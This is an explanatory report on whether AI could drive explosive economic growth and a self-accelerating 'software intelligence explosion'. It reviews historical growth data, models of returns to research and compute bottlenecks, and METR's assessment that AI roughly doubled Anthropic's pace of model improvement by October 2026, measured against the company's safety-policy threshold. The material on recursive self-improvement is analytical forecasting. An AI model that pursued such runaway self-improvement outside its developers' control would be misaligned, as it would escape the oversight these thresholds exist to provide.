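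Davidson estimated a probability of more than 10% that growth would exceed 30% a year at some point this century. He combined a chance of more than 30% that good enough AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one in three that such AI would then produce growth that fast. The second estimate matters more for Cotra's forecast, because she expects AI that beats every human expert at remote work in the early 2030s. That estimate is compatible with a "pretty good chance", but it covers the whole century and assumes robots as capable as the software. Davidson also thought in 2021 that economic data gave reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years. If explosive growth began only in the early 2040s, Cotra's 10,000 years of change would have to happen in less than a decade.

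### Can anyone know how fast the ancient world grew?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel made the most thorough critique of the historical argument in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which reviewed the data behind it. He found very little support for steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates didn't clearly show steady acceleration either, and he gave about a one-in-three chance that they were useless for settling the question.

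The acceleration in Kremer's table depends heavily on his population estimate for AD 1. He puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, which means annual growth rose from 0.037% before AD 1 to 0.061% after it. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, or 50% higher, growth instead fell from 0.042% to 0.034%.

Kremer pointed out that random errors in the population data would tend to hide the effect he found. If a population is underestimated in one period, the growth that follows looks too fast, which links small populations with rapid growth. He also got similar results with three other sets of population estimates. These points answer the concern about random error well, but they are less convincing if the people who compiled the different sets relied on the same sparse evidence.

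Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the review with Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 might be worthless, but thought losing them mattered less than Garfinkel believed. Growth was clearly much slower over the very long run than it is today and rose between 1500 and the 20th century, so those figures had supplied only one of several comparisons. Karnofsky came close to this view in *A note on historical economic growth*, calling the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

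### One jump or a long acceleration

Garfinkel thought that a single transition explained the record at least as well. Farming societies depended on muscle, wind and wood for energy, most of their people were poor and uneducated, and organised research hardly existed. All of that changed within a few centuries. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised wages in England, and that high wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth inventing. On this account, growth sped up because an industrial economy replaced a farming one, which gives no reason to expect it to speed up again.

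Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Roodman's own work. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700 and ran it forward, actual world output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also far above what the model predicted from earlier data, so a smooth curve with some random noise doesn't describe the Industrial Revolution well. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

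Christiano objected that the best data, from 1500 onward, show growth rising gradually, and that a model with several separate growth rates can fit almost anything because it has more numbers to adjust. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would also look gradual. Potatoes and maize from the Americas had also fed a one-off surge in population during that period.

Roodman objected in his reply to the review that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). Any B above 0 produces acceleration. Garfinkel's own estimate of B, from population figures up to 1700, ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both steady growth (B = 0) and a good deal of acceleration, so the early figures are not enough to tell which occurred.

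Even a history of jumps would not prove the sceptics right. Hanson describes past growth as a series of jumps, and he drew from it the most extreme forecast of all. Davidson argues that anyone who believes in sudden increases has to explain why there won't be another. Garfinkel could reply that he doesn't need to rule one out, because he claimed only that people have less reason to expect a new explosion than Kremer's curve suggests. He also thought it plausible that we are very ignorant about what drives growth. Christiano's conclusion from history was "maybe, maybe not", which he considered a large departure from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past.

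### The weight of the last 150 years

The sceptics' best evidence is the record of modern growth. Statisticians have measured modern growth far better than anyone can reconstruct ancient growth, and the leading economies have kept growing at close to 2% per person a year through several waves of major invention. The year 2050 is fairly near, and Davidson himself gives this record more weight in forecasts of the near future.

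But steady growth is hard to explain. In most models that try to account for technical progress, growth stays constant only if some quantity has exactly the right value. Growth accelerates towards infinity if the value is slightly higher and dies away if it is slightly lower. Davidson took this as a reason to suspect that the steady growth of the last century and a half was a passing phase, although he noted one model, by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which market forces keep growth steady by themselves. If it was a passing phase, it could end in stagnation as easily as in explosive growth.

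If Davidson is right about the demographic transition, the modern record shows how economies grow when they can't manufacture workers. That makes it good evidence about growth through 2050 if AI remains a tool that people use, but poor evidence if AI and robots can take over nearly every job, including making more AI and robots. If some necessary work still requires people, economies could only partly turn extra output into extra workers, and growth could remain much closer to 2% than models of full automation imply.

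## Can AI research keep speeding itself up?

Cotra estimates that it would take about twelve months to go from automated AI research to AI vastly beyond human ability. That leaves little time to build new chip factories, so her estimate depends mainly on Davidson's software loop. In this loop, AI researchers look for compute multipliers, which are software improvements that give the result of more compute without adding any. Each multiplier lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers to look for the next one.

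In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether progress could keep accelerating if the stock of AI chips stopped growing on the day AI took over all AI research. They hold hardware fixed to see what software could do alone, not because they expect companies to stop buying chips. If software alone could do a great deal, most proposals for governing AI would soon be out of date, because they rely on tracking chips.

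### A research staff that doubles itself

The loop would start with a very large number of AI researchers. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so after training, a company can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands and would reach many millions within a few years. The first AI able to do all of the research might be slow. If it had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But running each copy takes less compute as software improves. Eth and Davidson put the recent doubling time of software efficiency at about six months, and guessed that the AI researchers might cut it to a month or two.

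Whether progress then speeds up further depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of researchers only doubles.

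If the next doubling takes only three papers instead of six, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in this toy example efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates when the work needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

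### The dividing line at r = 1

Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. They count a gain in a model's ability as one doubling of efficiency if it adds as much to research output as running twice as many copies would.

If software doubles r times whenever total effort doubles, then one doubling of software requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If research effort rises in step with software efficiency, twice as much effort is available each time, so the time needed changes by a factor of

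2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first took 30 days, the next three would take 24, 19 and 15 days, and ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take less than four and a half months. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. After a 30-day first doubling, the next three would take 36, 42 and 50 days, and ten doublings would take about two years. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. In terms of the idea production function, r equals λ/(1−φ), so r > 1 is equivalent to the earlier condition λ + φ > 1.

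The formula assumes that ten researchers achieve as much in one month as one researcher does in ten months. If they get in each other's way, fast paths slow down and fading paths fade more slowly, so both come closer to steady growth.

Progress could be fast for a while even as it slows down. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which the first doubling of software takes three days and r is 0.9. The first year would bring about 30 doublings, which they equate to five years of AI progress at the recent pace. The second year would bring about one and a half years' worth, and the third about one. So AI could advance a long way in Cotra's twelve months even if r is below 1, provided the loop starts quickly enough.

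### Where the estimates of r come from

AI systems have not yet run a research field by themselves, so the estimates come from human research. The most relevant one covers image recognition from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI compared the fall in the compute needed to train such systems with the growth in the number of researchers publishing on them. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson list it with figures for other kinds of software. The last column applies the formula above.

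| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.59 |

The figure for algorithms in general is the least reliable. It comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of roughly 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. For language models, which matter most here, Epoch had only a preliminary analysis suggesting that r was at least as high as for image recognition.

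Eth and Davidson then made two upward adjustments. Much progress comes after the main training, from fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools, and they thought accounting for this might double r. Accounting for new abilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, might double it again. Their best guess was then between 1 and 4. Davidson had estimated an even higher r for computer hardware, about 7, though he may have overestimated it.

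They made their largest downward adjustment for the fixed stock of chips, because all the historical progress took place while compute was growing quickly. Without that growth, they put r at 0.5 to 2. They gave a 30% to 60% probability that software progress would accelerate by itself under these conditions, though they were reluctant to give a number.

Their final range runs from below 1 to above 1, and it rests more on judgement than on data. Halving the image recognition estimate to allow for fixed hardware would lower it to 0.7. So the case for acceleration depends heavily on how much past progress came from researchers and how much came from their chips.

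### Ideas need testing

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training idea works. If a company has a million AI researchers but the same chips as before, each has very little compute for experiments, and most might have to wait in a queue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards AI that designs its own successor, but adds the condition "given enough compute".

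Eth and Davidson have several replies. A multiplier that reduces the compute needed for training also reduces the compute needed for experiments, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Researchers with plenty of time to think could catch bugs before a run, choose their experiments more carefully and stop a run once they had learned what they needed. They could also work on tools and prompts, which take little compute to test.

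The reply that better software lets experiments use less compute holds only if useful experiments stay the same size. Eth and Davidson concede that tests on small models may reveal little about systems many generations ahead. If experiments have to grow with the best models, a company may not be able to run more of them as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They treat research effort, F, as the product of research compute, K, and labour, L, combined in a standard economic formula:

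F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weight, and labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

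When σ is above 1, the condition for runaway progress is still λ + φ > 1. When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, and runaway progress requires φ > 1. Ideas would then become easier to find so quickly that a fixed human staff could produce runaway progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. On this basis they estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow a software explosion.

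They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, rather than just compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because models grew so fast that experiments near the frontier became more expensive relative to wages, even as each unit of compute became cheaper. Companies kept shifting their spending from staff to compute anyway.

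The simpler version of the model has better data. But adding the size of the companies' training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the simpler version were right.

The evidence is thin either way. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training. If the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong. The data also come from years in which companies hired more people and bought more chips at the same time. An explosion on fixed hardware would multiply labour, perhaps thousands of times, without adding chips, which no company has tried.

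### How strong the loop was in 2026

A year later, the two economists and seven others wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). It cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. The earlier study had assumed that experiments used a third as much compute as final runs. A wrong ratio would not have changed that study's results as long as the ratio stayed constant, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about one of the two main inputs.

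Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value of σ by looking at the strength of the whole loop. Progress in software accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per gain in AI capability × gain in capability per gain in software efficiency > 1

The returns to research are r, as before. Eth and Davidson in effect assumed that the other two numbers multiply to 1, because they were describing a time when AI does all the research. The longer formula can also describe a company where people still do much of the research.

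Cunningham and colleagues took r to be about 1, based on an estimate that software efficiency had been tripling each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points on the index when training compute rises 2.7-fold, and they assumed that an equal rise in software efficiency has the same effect. The loop is therefore strong enough if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

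Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in researchers' productivity is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made the company's researchers four times as productive over that period. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that estimate, but even a fourfold gain would average only 9% a point. At that rate, the feedback loop would have a little under 60% of the strength needed for AI research to keep speeding itself up. AI could still be speeding up research a good deal, but progress would slow if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

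Other published figures would change this conclusion. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain per point would exceed it. But research inputs may also have grown faster recently, which would lower r. The gain per point is probably rising too, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

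In a note for METR (2026) about an earlier version of the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is better evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in mid-2026 than that it can't do so later.

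### Waiting for the next model

Training a leading model takes compute and can also take months. If each generation has to finish training before it can improve the next, a large staff of AI researchers would spend much of its time waiting.

Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. In an example by Eth and Davidson, a 30-fold improvement might make each run three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for building a more powerful model. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before, any number of runs fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each is 25% shorter. Davidson estimated that retraining would lengthen the period between automated research and strongly superhuman AI by a factor of one to three. Twelve months might become three years, which would still leave more than a decade before 2050 for the progress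 Cotra forecasts.

But runs can't keep getting shorter forever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, focuses on this limit and calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time". An AI can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Improvements to the main training take months. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date, so capability can't become infinite, however much each improvement adds.

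*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests a less extreme path, in which growth speeds up as machines replace people in the research loop, settles at a much faster steady rate, and eventually levels off. For Cotra's forecast, how fast that steady rate is matters more than whether the growth curve has a vertical asymptote. The paper notes that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade of AI progress every year.

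### Low-hanging fruit

AI might also run out of the kinds of improvements it is good at making. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. They were responding to the common observation that AI agents now contribute to leading research without human help but take only the low-hanging fruit.

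The value of r already allows for improvements getting harder to find for everyone. A separate worry is that AI will quickly make the easy improvements and be unable to make the rest. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two necessary processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stalls. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when it makes a finished model run faster, and to help less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

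This is a good reason to expect short spurts of progress while AI can do only some of the work. It is a weaker reason once AI can do all of it, because no work would be left that only people can do. Even before then, human researchers would move to the tasks AI does worst. Eth and Davidson note that if AI did 95% of the tasks, people could put about 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5% as they do now.

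A related problem could remain after full automation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that training methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best ideas may therefore help only when companies train with more compute than before, which a fixed stock of chips would not allow. But researchers may have found methods suited to growing compute because compute was growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other methods, though nobody knows how well those would work.

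### How much room there is to improve

Software can improve only so much on a given set of chips, and r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Some limits are close. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands, with no obvious end.

Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above the first AI that can automate research. They compare AI with the human brain, which by common estimates performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, thirty years of learning would take about 10^24 operations. The largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26, and the first fully automated researchers will probably need more. That suggests training could become at least 100 times as efficient just by matching human learning. The estimate for the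 brain is very uncertain, and it shows only that some improvement is possible, not how much.

Progress could also stop well short of any physical limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions the limits of neural networks as a type of program and the limits of training data, which lack much of what people know but never write down. More efficient training does not supply this missing information. Some researchers argue that most of the apparent improvement in algorithms has come from better data. In reply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help create new training material, including practice tasks from which models learn by trial and error. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

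### Years of AI progress in months

Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate recent AI progress at six doublings a year, counting software, hardware and spending together. If r were 1.5 and the first doubling took a month, 30 doublings would take less than five months. That would equal five years of AI progress at the recent rate, but software would have to become a billion times as efficient before r fell.

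In its article on the three types of intelligence explosion, Forethought estimates that the theoretical top speed of AI progress is about 100 times the recent pace. Effective training compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the software, would then double about once a day instead of every three months. A month at that speed would bring about eight years of AI progress. Forethought adds that technical or human bottlenecks could keep the real maximum lower.

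Cotra's suggestion that decades of AI progress might fit into a year or two requires much more room for improvement. At four to six doublings a year, ten years of progress is 40 to 60 doublings, or a gain of between a trillionfold and a billion-billionfold. If all of that had to come from software, the comparison with the brain would support only a small part of it, since a hundredfold gain equals one to two years of progress at that rate. The required gain would be smaller if ordinary AI progress were going to slow down anyway, for instance because companies could no longer afford to expand their compute so fast. New chips would also help. But on present evidence, a few years of AI progress within one year is much easier to defend than a few decades.

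Better software alone would also change little in the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, so it could run quickly while AI remained poor at work where success is hard to define or data are scarce. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and imagine solutions to old mathematical puzzles and advances in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

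Even AI with broad abilities would start with the chips, power stations and laboratories that people had already built. It could design a better battery in an afternoon, but someone would still have to mine the lithium and build the factory.

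## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. METR, where Cotra now works, reached that judgement after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. The public can't see most of the evidence, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI made programmers slower.

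### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Cotra cites that experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming at the time.

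The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

These people knew their own code unusually well, so they had less to gain from AI than most programmers. But their mistake matters because much of the later evidence consists of researchers' estimates of their own speed.

METR then started a larger trial with newer tools. It included about 40 developers and 300 tasks as of METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest that newer models do speed developers up, but by then the method had become unreliable. Developers could hold back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, which would leave out the work where AI helped most. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one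 task took.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers a whole company instead of single tasks. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, but that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

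Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the pace seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, dating unreleased models by the day most employees got access. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the old pace.

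That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this might be because the main analysis underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

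Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. In a study listed among METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

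Anthropic's staff disagreed on whether AI was already speeding up AI research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

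Readers can't check METR's reasoning about the causes. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

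So the 80% figure depends on trust in METR, which relies on donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

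The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the unpublished evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the published evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he reads METR as implying that the index is only the part of its evidence it was allowed to show. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz believes METR's staff were similarly doubtful when they started. If so, they were not looking for a reason to conclude that the speed-up was twofold.

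### A rival explanation for the jump

A similar jump had happened once before, when AI agents couldn't yet do much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Around that time, companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and is rewarded for success.

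Soon after METR's report came out, a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of posts by a pseudonymous writer, offered a shared explanation for the two jumps. OpenAI's models accounted for the jump in 2024, and Anthropic's models showed none until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two, so the field as a whole has not sped up twice to four times its original pace. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year or more earlier.

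This explanation doesn't require any contribution from AI, and it fits METR's own view that other factors mattered in late 2025. To rebut it, METR would have to rely on its evidence, which Anthropic redacted, about what was driving progress by October 2026. Until someone publishes that evidence, the doubling will be better supported than any claim about what caused it.

The size of the lasting change is also uncertain. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, during the period. dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by growth about 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted the points quite well. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue for a jump with no change of pace, but that the unreleased models' scores make this hard to maintain.

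### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the levels of AI capability at which the company expects to need stronger precautions. One of these levels is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version of the policy sets two conditions for reaching it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of AI R&D rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

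Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the company was less sure in a private version, where its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

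Anthropic then wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version.

The dispute is partly about the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so twice that pace may be less than twice its fastest earlier pace. But AI was already giving some help by 2025, which would make METR's baseline too fast. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone would account for a pace 1.8 times the baseline, though under the policy it only has to be a plausible cause of the whole doubling. METR's central estimate supports Cotra, but an estimate of 1.3, which METR also considers possible, would put Anthropic well short of the threshold.

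### From a doubled pace to researchers ten times as fast

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Cotra thinks that if Anthropic's overall progress has doubled, its labour uplift must be much larger than two.

She begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose software supplied a share s of the earlier growth and additional chips supplied the rest. If compute multipliers now arrive m times as fast while compute grows as before, the new overall pace is

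s × m + (1 − s)

For this to equal 2, m must be 1 + 1/s. That makes m 3 if software supplied half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it AI caused.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally in finding compute multipliers, and that they combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four times as fast to double output and nine times as fast to triple it. This gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

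Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Growth in staff and compute used to make up for this, but hiring can't keep pace with the new speed, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain that speed. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift must be a factor of about 10, though she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. She compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many employees would achieve less than this, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

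Her result depends heavily on METR's central estimate and on the equal weights. The table shows her calculation repeated on the assumption that software supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. These figures don't yet allow for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace relative to before | Speed-up in compute multipliers | Labour uplift if labour and compute matter equally | Labour uplift if compute matters twice as much |
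|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 | 3 to 4 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 | 4 to 6 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 | 16 to 27 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 | 64 to 125 |

Cotra's formula gives an uplift of 2 to 25 across METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The uplift would be lower if researchers could easily replace experiments with more thought. If thought were such a poor substitute for experiments that unlimited labour could only double research output, no labour uplift could explain compute multipliers arriving 2.5 times as fast. Part of the change would have to come from something else, such as more compute for experiments.

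### Twelve times faster, by their own account

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In October they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That number comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down, so the figure of 12 could be far too high. It is close to 10, but that adds only a little support because both numbers could easily be wrong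 by a factor of two or more.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output must have grown by less. Kwa (2026), in a METR note, calculated that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' speed. He assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before. That may well be wrong, because AI tends to make code easier to write, which gives people less reason to keep it short. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

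These signs make it fairly likely that researchers at Anthropic were working at least twice as fast with AI by late 2026. It is possible that they were working ten times as fast, but much less certain.

### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra also makes a larger claim. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR's public data show one steady pace of improvement before October 2025 and a faster one after it. They don't yet show compounding, which would eventually make the pace keep rising, but a year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to tell a rising pace from a steady one.

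Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers each link in the feedback loop. He now thinks the link from AI capability to research labour is much stronger, because each gain in capability has added more labour than he expected. He changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour can make up for limited compute. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme bottleneck view. It doesn't test the moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which he finds more plausible. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

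A rough check against Cunningham and colleagues' threshold supports the same conclusion. The threshold is a gain in research effort of about 15% per point on Epoch's index. By dprkay's reading of the graph, AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year, so if the whole tenfold uplift came in one such year, the gain would average about 8% a point. The two indices may not use exactly the same scale, and higher returns to research would lower the threshold, but even Cotra's estimate of the uplift doesn't show that the loop is strong enough.

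### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have found

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents finished 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026 and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

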